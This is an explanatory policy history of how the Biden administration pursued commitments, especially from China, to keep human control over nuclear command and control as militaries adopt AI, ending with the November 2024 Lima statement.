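# How the Biden administration came to prioritize AI in nuclear command and control in its talks with China

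## What the United States pledged about AI and nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said this was the first time the two countries had made this statement.

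The Lima statement concerns artificial intelligence, although the sentence does not contain the term. Armed forces are adopting AI in most of their work, and many governments and experts fear that using it in nuclear operations would make war by miscalculation more likely. The United States had made its own, more broadly worded pledge in 2022. American officials then sought similar pledges from other nuclear powers, and eventually raised the issue with China in bilateral talks on AI.

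### From a sensor warning to a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders, and carry and execute orders about nuclear weapons. The American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It must ensure that a president's order always gets through, even after an attack, and that no weapon ever goes off by accident or without the president's authority. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls these competing demands the "always/never" requirement.

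The sequence starts with warning, which the Pentagon's nuclear handbook divides into four steps in its chapter *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. First, satellites and radars detect a launch. Staff then combine the sensor data with intelligence reports. Next, automated displays show the event, and operators check it by voice with the sensor sites. Finally, the commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defense command, judges whether North America is under attack. The system is designed to use two kinds of evidence that rely on different physics, such as an infrared satellite image and a radar track, so that a fault in one type of sensor is not mistaken for an attack.

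Computers already do much of this work, and AI would extend what they do. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, AI could give leaders more time by processing large volumes of satellite, radar and signals data.

The assessment then goes over an emergency conference line to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Advisers brief the president on what a strike could achieve and on its diplomatic and legal consequences. Planners have prepared the options beforehand by matching weapons to targets. Only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. AI could revise the plans as targets change, summarize reports or rank the options. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) credits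 AI with faster decision-making and better targeting, but warns that the same systems bring new vulnerabilities that could lead to inadvertent escalation.

If the president orders a strike, command centers send messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Aircraft can relay the messages if an attack has destroyed the centers on the ground. Crews check that the order is genuine and carry it out. AI could help protect the communication links or find a route around damaged ones. It could also, in principle, validate the order and release the weapon without a crew.

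Some of these uses are more dangerous than others. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article on costs and benefits, suggests as a rough test that an application carries less risk if the stakes are low and people have time to review the output, can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and can isolate the system when it fails. Software that schedules maintenance would easily meet these conditions. It would be hard for warning software to meet them, because an intercontinental missile can reach the United States in under thirty minutes, which leaves little time for review.

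### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers classify automated systems by the role a person plays in them. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists the three usual categories. With a human in the loop, a system cannot take a given action until a person authorizes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part.

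The Pentagon adopted its definition of a human "in the loop" in 2012 for weapons that engage targets, and the definition is hard to apply to NC3, which contains many loops. Suppose software classifies a heat signature as a missile. If an officer must confirm the finding before it reaches the president's conference, the officer is in the loop. If the report goes out unless the officer cancels it, the officer is on the loop. The president makes the final decision either way, so a promise about the final decision would permit both designs.

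SIPRI found little clarity about national positions or the meaning of the main terms, including "human control". Its earlier paper, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025), suggested that states work out exactly how much human control they require.

### The commission and the working paper

The American pledge goes back to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created. In its 2021 final report, the commission urged the government to affirm publicly that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" ("employment" is the official US word for use). The report's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommended including the statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic public account of nuclear policy, and then pressing Russia and China to issue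 similar ones.

The commissioners regarded this as existing policy, since the president's explicit authorization was already required. They argued that stating it publicly could make other countries less afraid of a surprise American strike run by AI. They also described a prisoner's dilemma in which a country has a reason to automate its nuclear command if it believes its rivals are automating theirs, but loses that reason if it is confident they are not. The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify such promises. They added in a footnote that some leaders might hand launch authority to machines because they trust machines more than their own officers, and that a political agreement would probably not change those leaders' minds.

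The commission proposed that only humans authorize the use of nuclear weapons, but it did not want to exclude AI from NC3 altogether. In another footnote, it recommended AI for early warning, launch detection and "multi-sensor fusion", which means checking one sensor's detection against others to weed out false alarms.

Britain was the first Western nuclear power to make a pledge about AI and nuclear weapons. In its June 2022 defense AI strategy, the British government promised that human political control of its nuclear weapons would continue "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", as the Arms Control Association notes. A few weeks later, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint text to the August 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes those three countries, Russia and China as the five nuclear-weapon states.

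That text, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), is a working paper, a proposal by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for the conference to consider. In the seventh of nine items on reducing nuclear risk, the three governments promised, "consistent with long-standing policy", to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. They did not mention AI, but their promise went well beyond the commission's formula because it covered the work before and after authorization as well as authorization itself.

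### What the Nuclear Posture Review covers

The Biden administration repeated the promise on its own behalf in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), published on 27 October. The review states that "in all cases" the United States will keep a human "in the loop" for every action that is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. As before, the promise does not mention AI. It comes at the end of a paragraph about accidental and unauthorized use, after assurances that US missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert and that the president would have time to deliberate in the most plausible scenarios. The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a summary written for Congress that December, omits the promise.

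The wording is broad. "Informing" covers the warning and assessment that come before a decision, and presumably the advice and options that a president hears. "Executing" covers sending the order to the crews and what they do with it. The pledge would therefore be broken if a president chose freely but relied on a warning that no person had checked, if that warning counts as critical.

The pledge also pairs "initiate" with "terminate". An order to stop has to travel through the same network as an order to start, possibly after that network has been attacked. On a plain reading, software could not order a halt by itself or carry one out without a person's authorization. Even an automatic halt is risky, because a false one would disable the deterrent and so violate the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

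The Pentagon did not list the critical actions. It also did not specify how much time the human needs, or whether that person must be able to check a machine's conclusion against other evidence. Most importantly, the pledge allows AI inside NC3 to detect, sort, compare and recommend, as long as a person authorizes each critical action.

That permission matters in practice because the United States is rebuilding the whole system. NC3 last had a significant upgrade in the 1980s, according to Cortino and Murphy, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernizing it from 2025 through 2034. The improvements planned in the Review include better attack warning and "advanced decision support technology." General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear operations, said the command would use AI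 "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### An internal rule and an act of Congress

The pledge was a statement of policy for two years before it became an instruction to government agencies in October 2024. That month, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that called for a separate document with detailed rules, and the administration released the two together, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The rules, in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), also required the armed forces to follow the Political Declaration, a non-binding US-led text on military AI.

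The framework prohibits nine uses of AI. Most, such as tracking people for exercising their constitutional rights, concern civil liberties. The ninth bars agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. This repeats the Review's language almost word for word but applies it expressly to AI. The list forbids using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing these things, so an agency whose officers gradually stopped questioning an AI system's output would not clearly have broken the rule.

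A different part of the framework addresses that danger by requiring agencies to test "high-impact" AI in realistic conditions, train its operators and guard against "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine too readily. High-impact AI includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that could create significant risks to national security. Nuclear warning software seems to qualify, though the framework doesn't list it as an example.

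In June 2026 President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which appears to have ended the framework's ban after about twenty months. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to keeping a human on the loop than in the loop. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may contain a nuclear rule. His administration had still held to the policy itself in May 2026, when it promised in a report for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, according to the Arms Control Association.

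Congress had meanwhile written its own version into section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. Biden signed the act on 23 December 2024, five weeks after Lima, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. In U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, legislators welcome AI as a way to strengthen early warning networks and strategic communications and to make planning more efficient, but declare it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards they name include the validation of messages from commanders and the principle of "positive human actions" in executing a president's decision. The section does not require a human to check the information on which the president acts, and it creates no penalty or duty to report.

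In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode, which helped develop section 1638, called it the first US policy on AI in NC3. The framework's ban came two months earlier, but a president cannot rescind section 1638 by memorandum because it is a statute.

The table sets the American texts beside the Lima statement.

| Text | Wording on human control | Stages covered | Names AI? |
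|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" | Decision | Yes |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, August 2022 | "human control and involvement", for actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on use | Information, decision, execution | No |
| Department of Defense, October 2022 | A human "in the loop", for actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to start and end use | Information, decision, execution | No |
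| White House framework, October 2024 | No use of AI meant to remove the human from those same actions | Information, decision, execution | Yes |
| White House readout from Lima, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision | Not in the sentence itself |
| U.S. Congress, December 2024 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | Execution, including the checking of orders | Yes |

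The Lima statement is closest in scope to the commission's 2021 proposal. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information that leads to the decision, the execution of the order or the ending of a nuclear exchange. Its wording is also weaker than that of the Review, in which the United States declared what it "will maintain", because the two presidents affirmed only a "need". A military could let AI produce the warning, draft the options and transmit the order and still claim to honor the Lima statement, as long as a person made the decision to use the weapons.

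## Why the issue moved from multilateral forums to talks with China

By the end of 2022, the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, but Russia and China had not. Over the next two years, the Biden administration tried to get them to make the same commitment through a declaration open to every state, joint measures by the five nuclear-weapon states, and arms control talks with China. These efforts overlapped. American officials were still asking for a five-power pledge in July 2024, two months after the AI talks with China had begun.

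### The declaration that lost its nuclear clause

On 16 February 2023 the State Department presented its Political Declaration at a summit on military AI in The Hague. The declaration listed twelve voluntary practices for armed forces, such as legal reviews, testing and training. In the second, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, the State Department asked states to keep humans in control of every step critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. It took the clause from the working paper of August 2022, in which three nuclear powers had described what they themselves would do, and addressed it to all states, most of which have no nuclear weapons.

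Eight months after the United States announced the declaration, no other government had publicly endorsed it, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. More than fifty governments at the summit, including China, joined a separate, looser "call to action" that promised to keep humans "responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI. The organizers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

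The United States then renegotiated its text. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration (Steene and Jenks, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023). Twelve days later, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 states besides the United States, but not China. By May 2024, the total was 55.

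The governments that endorsed the final declaration did not promise in it to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The text, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces, has ten measures and does not mention nuclear weapons. This is often misunderstood because the February version had the same title and included a nuclear clause, which the press covered prominently. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called the clause "a cardinal proposal".

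The nuclear measure was the only one of the twelve February measures that the negotiators dropped entirely from the November text. Ten remained, with changes in wording, and the measure on continuing to discuss the subject moved to a list of commitments at the end. The negotiators also cut a phrase asking personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but added a warning about automation bias.

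Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the official reason for removing the clause on 13 November. She said many governments had welcomed it, but consultations had shown that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion", and the United States did not want the clause to become a "stumbling block" (Breaking Defense, *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China*, 2023).

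Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that many signatories were reluctant to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. The texts fit this explanation well, though they don't prove it. The February clause described nuclear use as a "sovereign decision", and endorsing it meant accepting a rule about how to make that decision. Austria, Ireland, Malta and San Marino, which all endorsed the November version, belong to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Their governments would have had difficulty accepting the earlier wording.

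The final declaration may still apply to some nuclear software. Its measures cover "military AI capabilities" in general, and Jenks and Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the text, read that term to include decision support and the fusion of intelligence data. Under that reading, a state that put AI into its warning network would be expected to test it and train its operators. But none of the ten measures would require a person to authorize a launch.

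China did not sign the declaration even after the clause was removed. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that Beijing wanted to counterbalance American efforts to set standards for military AI, and that it often resists endorsing "responsible" practices because it considers the word politically charged. Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* cites analysts who thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options. Depp noted that India, Pakistan and Israel had not signed either. The only nuclear-armed signatories were the three states that had already made the pledge, so keeping the clause would not have bound any new nuclear power.

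### A pledge by the five nuclear-weapon states

Depp thought the better venue was the P5, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, whose diplomats meet regularly to discuss nuclear issues. The group had the right members for a nuclear pledge, but Russia or China could block one because a joint measure needs the consent of all five.

In a speech to the Arms Control Association in Washington on 2 June 2023, Jake Sullivan had proposed keeping a human in the loop for "command, control, and employment of nuclear weapons" (Sullivan 2023, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*). He said the five nuclear-weapon states could begin by notifying one another of missile launches, a "small step" that might build momentum for others. Those later steps were the human in the loop, crisis communication channels, openness about doctrine and budgets, and guardrails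 for non-nuclear weapons that could affect nuclear deterrence. Sullivan discussed AI in a different part of the speech and did not present the human in the loop as an AI measure. In mid-2023, then, the proposal was a secondary item on an agenda for nuclear risk reduction, meaning measures against mistake and miscalculation that leave the number of weapons unchanged.

Sullivan also argued in the speech that Cold War rivals had kept "strategic stability", roughly the effort to prevent nuclear war and arms races, separate from their other disputes, and that China had shown no willingness to do the same. China would not disclose the size of its nuclear forces or give notice of launches, even though it was on track for as many as 1,500 warheads by 2035. The administration offered talks without preconditions. Asked about China afterward, Sullivan said the United States would neither demand talks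 nor beg for them: "We're ready to talk when you're ready to talk." Breaking Defense's *White House pushes P-5 agreement on missile launch notification* (2023) described the administration as turning to multilateral forums because its bilateral talks were faltering. The administration later moved in the opposite direction, toward talks with Beijing, which suggests that officials were looking for any forum that worked.

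Russia was at least as difficult. Earlier in 2023, President Vladimir Putin had suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The day before Sullivan spoke, the United States stopped sending Russia some of the notifications the treaty requires. Jenkins told senators in May 2024 that Russia would discuss arms control only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *The Future of Arms Control and Deterrence* (2025).

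Russia might have balked at this pledge anyway. Depp expected pushback because Russia champions nuclear systems that "blur the line of human control". GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* cites a milder view from Alex Brideau, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group. He thought Washington wanted a public assurance and was not accusing Russia or China of automating their nuclear command, but that Russia might prefer to leave the matter ambiguous.

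In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, repeated the American request, saying the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", Asia Financial reported. That July, at a side event of a Non-Proliferation Treaty meeting in Geneva, the State Department's Alexandra Bell called human control an essential "red line with respect to the use of AI and automation", making explicit the link to AI that the 2022 working paper had left unstated. But the five had no consensus on any of Sullivan's proposals, according to Bell (2024), in *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*. Bell did not say who had blocked them, though she urged Russia and China to be more constructive.

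### Arms control talks with Beijing

China briefly took up Sullivan's offer of bilateral talks. On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, met Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, in Washington. The United States pressed for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical measures to reduce nuclear and space risks, according to a State Department statement quoted in Marianas Variety's *US says China reveals little in arms control talks*. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) lists "cooperation among five nuclear-weapon states" among the topics, which is broad enough to include Sullivan's P5 proposals.

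The Americans handed over a paper whose suggestions included better crisis communications, steps to lower tensions in space and advance notice of ballistic missile tests, according to Asia Financial. Its list, which may be incomplete, does not mention AI or a human in the loop. In January 2024 a White House official urged Beijing to respond to "our more substantive ideas on risk reduction", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control* (Hammer, 2024) reports that the State Department confirmed on 1 May that China had declined a second meeting and had given no substantive reply.

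Two weeks later Jenkins had to defend this record before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. She said that the department had heard nothing since November and that it was China's turn to respond. Senator James Risch, the committee's senior Republican, called the administration's hopes for talks with Russia and China "la-la land" and took China's rapid buildup as a sign that it did not intend to negotiate. The chairman, Benjamin Cardin, shared the frustration but thought the United States should never pass up a chance to talk.

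In February 2024, China suggested that the nuclear-weapon states negotiate a no-first-use treaty, in which they would promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. Jenkins said that the proposal had come as a surprise and was hard to reconcile with China's buildup, and that the United States was not considering it. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already rejected a no-first-use policy.

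On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that China would "hold off" on a new round of talks because the United States had continued to sell arms to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. "The responsibility fully lies with the US", Lin said, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024). He said China remained willing to communicate about arms control if the United States respected its "core interests". The State Department replied that tying the talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability".

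China had made its decision at least eleven weeks before the announcement, so some of the arms sales cannot have caused it. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists packages worth $300 million in December 2023, $75 million in February 2024 and $660 million in June, the last of which came after China had already turned down the meeting. Congress had also approved $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan in April. The earlier steps could have been the real reason, or China could have used Taiwan as a convenient explanation because it did not want to discuss its growing arsenal. Either way, China had linked nuclear talks to its wider dispute with Washington, as Sullivan had complained a year earlier.

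### What Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside

The AI talks came from a summit between Biden and Xi on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California. It took place nine days after the arms control consultations, which American officials still hoped would continue. The previous weekend, the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, had reported that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, relied on two unnamed sources.

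Other observers doubted that there would be a pledge. Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, wrote in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations; Xi speeches to PLA* (2023) that he would be "shocked" by one but had heard that the two sides might set up a working group on AI. He also thought Beijing would use such a group to complain about American technology controls, according to Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks*. Matt Murray, the US ambassador to the Asia-Pacific forum whose meeting had brought the leaders to California, did not expect an "agreement" on AI.

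As the doubters had expected, the presidents did not make the announcement that the *Post* had predicted for that week. Biden told reporters that the two countries would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues associated with artificial intelligence". According to Breaking Defense, neither Biden nor the White House summary of the meeting expressly linked AI to nuclear weapons. Asia Times went further, describing the planned talks as concerning "sensitive military functions", but it also saw no sign that a joint declaration was near. A year later in Lima, the presidents made a statement about nuclear weapons that did not cover drones.

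The administration was probably already considering the nuclear question. Before the summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that the White House wanted to talk with Beijing about limits on AI in nuclear command and control. It is less certain whether Biden raised the issue with Xi in person. In *China won’t rule out AI-controlled nuclear weapons*, an opinion piece in The Hill, Gordon Chang, a commentator very critical of Beijing, states that Biden did, but gives no source.

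The idea could also have come up in unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts. Breaking Defense interviewed several specialists about where the nuclear proposal might lead but does not mention any such dialogue. The omission is weak evidence that none took place, because participants usually keep these meetings private.

The Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* noted that the readout from Woodside also promised further working-level consultations on arms control and nonproliferation. The presidents had agreed to two sets of talks in which the United States could bring up nuclear command. By the time the AI talks opened in Geneva on 14 May 2024, China had declined to continue the arms control consultations. That refusal may explain why the Americans came to rely on the AI talks for the nuclear question, although this is an inference from the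 order of events. It cannot explain why the AI talks were created, since the two governments had agreed to them at Woodside, six months before they opened.

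## From the Geneva talks to the Lima statement

On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, the State Department's Paul Dean told reporters that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to total human control over nuclear weapons, The Japan Times reported. He added that a matching commitment from China and Russia would be "very welcome in a P5 context", according to the Washington Examiner's *US encourages China and Russia to make commitment on AI*.

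Dean also described the pledge more narrowly than the Pentagon had written it. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI", he said, as quoted in Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had also covered the actions that inform and execute a decision. Dean was summarizing the policy and had not changed it, but the sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed six months later has the same narrow scope.

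### Geneva, 14 May

Before the Geneva talks, the administration described a broad AI agenda rather than a nuclear one. According to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024), a senior official told reporters that the two sides would discuss emerging risks from advanced AI, each government's domestic response to them, American principles of AI safety and the role of international governance. The United States wanted no joint statement and would not negotiate over its export controls. Officials compared the talks to civilian efforts such as the Bletchley Declaration, from the British-led AI safety summit in 2023, and did not mention the Political Declaration on military AI.

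Reporters raised the issue of nuclear weapons. When one asked whether the United States would prioritize it, the official expected "a discussion of the full range of risks" and declined to be more specific, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The official also declined to say how likely a nuclear pledge was, but promised to raise China's growing use of AI in its armed forces, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Nuclear command could have come up in that discussion.

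Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. It drew its members from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The White House listed six bodies on the Chinese side:

- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
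- the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency
- the Cyberspace Administration
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission

Neither government named its defense ministry or armed forces among the participants. The Chinese co-chair, Yang Tao, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Sun Xiaobo, who had led the Chinese side in the November 2023 arms control consultations, came from a different department. Specialists in nuclear command may have advised either delegation from home, but a government would send other agencies to negotiate on that subject.

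Both governments published short readouts, neither of which mentioned nuclear weapons. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and reported that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". According to a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese foreign ministry wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance and "expressed a stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, took this to mean US controls on exports of advanced AI technology. The two sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks, and promised to keep working on what their presidents had agreed at Woodside.

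Harjani's RSIS commentary *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published a week after the Geneva meeting, proposed human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for future rounds.

### "Not agreed by China to date"

The first real information about China's position came on 24 June, at an event of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Ellen Nakashima of the *Washington Post* asked Chhabra whether nuclear command had come up in Geneva and whether the two sides had agreed to focus on it. He gave the American position, that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", and said allies widely shared it. When Nakashima asked whether that included China, he answered, "Not agreed by China to date", according to the event's transcript, *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024).

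The Washington Times (2024) reported that day that China had rejected the limits during the Geneva talks. Chhabra had not said so. His words could mean that China refused in Geneva or elsewhere, or that it did not respond to appeals like Dean's. According to a November agency report in Dawn, *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024), however, the Geneva talks "are not believed to have touched on nuclear weapons decision-making". Neither outlet gave a source, so it remains unclear whether the delegations discussed the matter.

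*The Washington Times* also listed three American goals for the talks: to agree on a "risk hierarchy" for military AI, to exchange information on how each side tests its systems, and to have China commit to keeping humans in the loop in nuclear command. The paper gave no source for this list either. If the list is right, the nuclear commitment was one of three military items, on top of the civilian agenda officials had described in May.

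Chhabra's account suggests that an early deal was unlikely. He said the two governments first had to agree on what the main risks were, and Americans who had taken part in unofficial dialogues on AI with Chinese experts had found little overlap between the two sides' views. He did not say whether those dialogues had covered nuclear command. Chinese participants sometimes argued, he said, that the West was in a position to worry about safety while they concentrated on deployment.

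Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, had sounded more hopeful at the same event that morning. He said China was reluctant to hold any discussion implying that it might limit its nuclear buildup, but "may be prepared to talk about other issues around nuclear issues". He turned immediately to AI, saying he thought both countries understood "on some level" the challenges it presents to military command and control, "particularly in the nuclear arena". No other American official is on record before Lima suggesting that Beijing might discuss AI in nuclear command while refusing to discuss its arsenal.

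### Sullivan in Beijing

Jake Sullivan visited China from 27 to 29 August, his first trip there as national security adviser. He and Foreign Minister Wang Yi reviewed the promises made at Woodside, including those on "AI safety and risk", according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024). According to the Chinese readout, which appears in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*, a second round of the AI dialogue would be held "at an appropriate time".

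Sullivan also met Xi and General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The meeting with Zhang was the first of its kind for an American official in eight years, and it gave the United States the access to military leaders that it had lacked in Geneva. Sullivan cited Taiwan, the South China Sea and cyber issues as examples of what the meeting was good for, according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). He did not mention AI in nuclear command, and no reporter asked about it.

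The visit kept the AI channel open and prepared for a last meeting between the presidents, which Sullivan thought likely at one of the autumn summits. The two governments do not seem to have held a second round of AI talks before then. If they didn't, officials probably settled the Lima wording through another channel. Sullivan's direct channel to Wang is the most likely one, but neither man's published remarks from August confirm this.

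### The Seoul blueprint

Less than two weeks later, on 10 September, China attended the second international summit on military AI, hosted by South Korea, but did not sign the statement endorsing the principle. The non-binding "Blueprint for Action" called for states to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). About 60 of the 100 countries present supported it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). The organizers had not invited Russia to this summit or to the first, held in The Hague in 2023.

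The blueprint's wording closely follows a clause that American negotiators had dropped from the Political Declaration ten months earlier. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes the dropped clause. Including similar wording may have reduced support for the blueprint, but the blueprint also contained many other commitments on military AI, and it is unclear from a refusal to sign which of them a government disliked.

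### What the two sides published in Lima

Biden and Xi met at Xi's hotel in Lima on 16 November, eleven days after Donald Trump's election victory. According to the White House readout, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence does not mention AI and is connected to it only by its position between a sentence on the risks of AI systems in general and one on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

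China released two accounts of the Lima meeting in English. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the main readout beside the American one. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs then gave a more detailed account in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

| Account | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Risks of AI systems | Military AI |
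|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | The leaders "affirmed the need" | Yes | "prudent and responsible manner" |
| Main Chinese readout | The presidents "stressed the need" | No | No |
| Chinese spokesperson's overview | The presidents "affirmed the need" | Yes | "prudent and responsible attitude" |

The difference between "stressed" and "affirmed" may just be a translator's choice. The rest of the nuclear sentence is the same in all three versions, which suggests that officials had agreed on it in advance. China also kept the sentence in its shorter readout while cutting those on AI risk and military AI, so Beijing was not trying to play it down.

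Sullivan later called the result a "joint statement", but it consists of matching sentences in separately published summaries. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines of Xi and Biden's last meeting* described it as the only notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the one from Woodside.

### Sullivan's answers to reporters

At the briefing in Lima, a reporter asked how imminent the threat was. Sullivan did not believe there was an imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He saw a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI failing to agree on anything about nuclear weapons or AI.

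Another reporter pointed out that China had turned down the Seoul text only weeks before, and asked whether Beijing had changed its mind, and how. "I can't speak to their decision-making", Sullivan said. Pressed again on whether the Chinese position had moved, he answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today", and left the reporters "to fill in the gaps", according to the White House transcript.

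Sullivan's answer is ambiguous. He may have meant that the United States had asked for the sentence at Woodside and China had refused, which would fit the *South China Morning Post*'s report, on the eve of that summit, that a pledge was coming. He may also only have been comparing two dates. He did accept the question's premise that the two governments had negotiated the sentence before the presidents met.

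Asked whether "nuclear risk reduction" referred to arms control, Sullivan distinguished the two, saying that arms control is about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He did not predict further steps, and he had no assurance that the Trump administration would build on this one.

### When the negotiation began

Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence took "more than a year of negotiation", but he said in an interview on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* that it had taken "nearly a year to negotiate".

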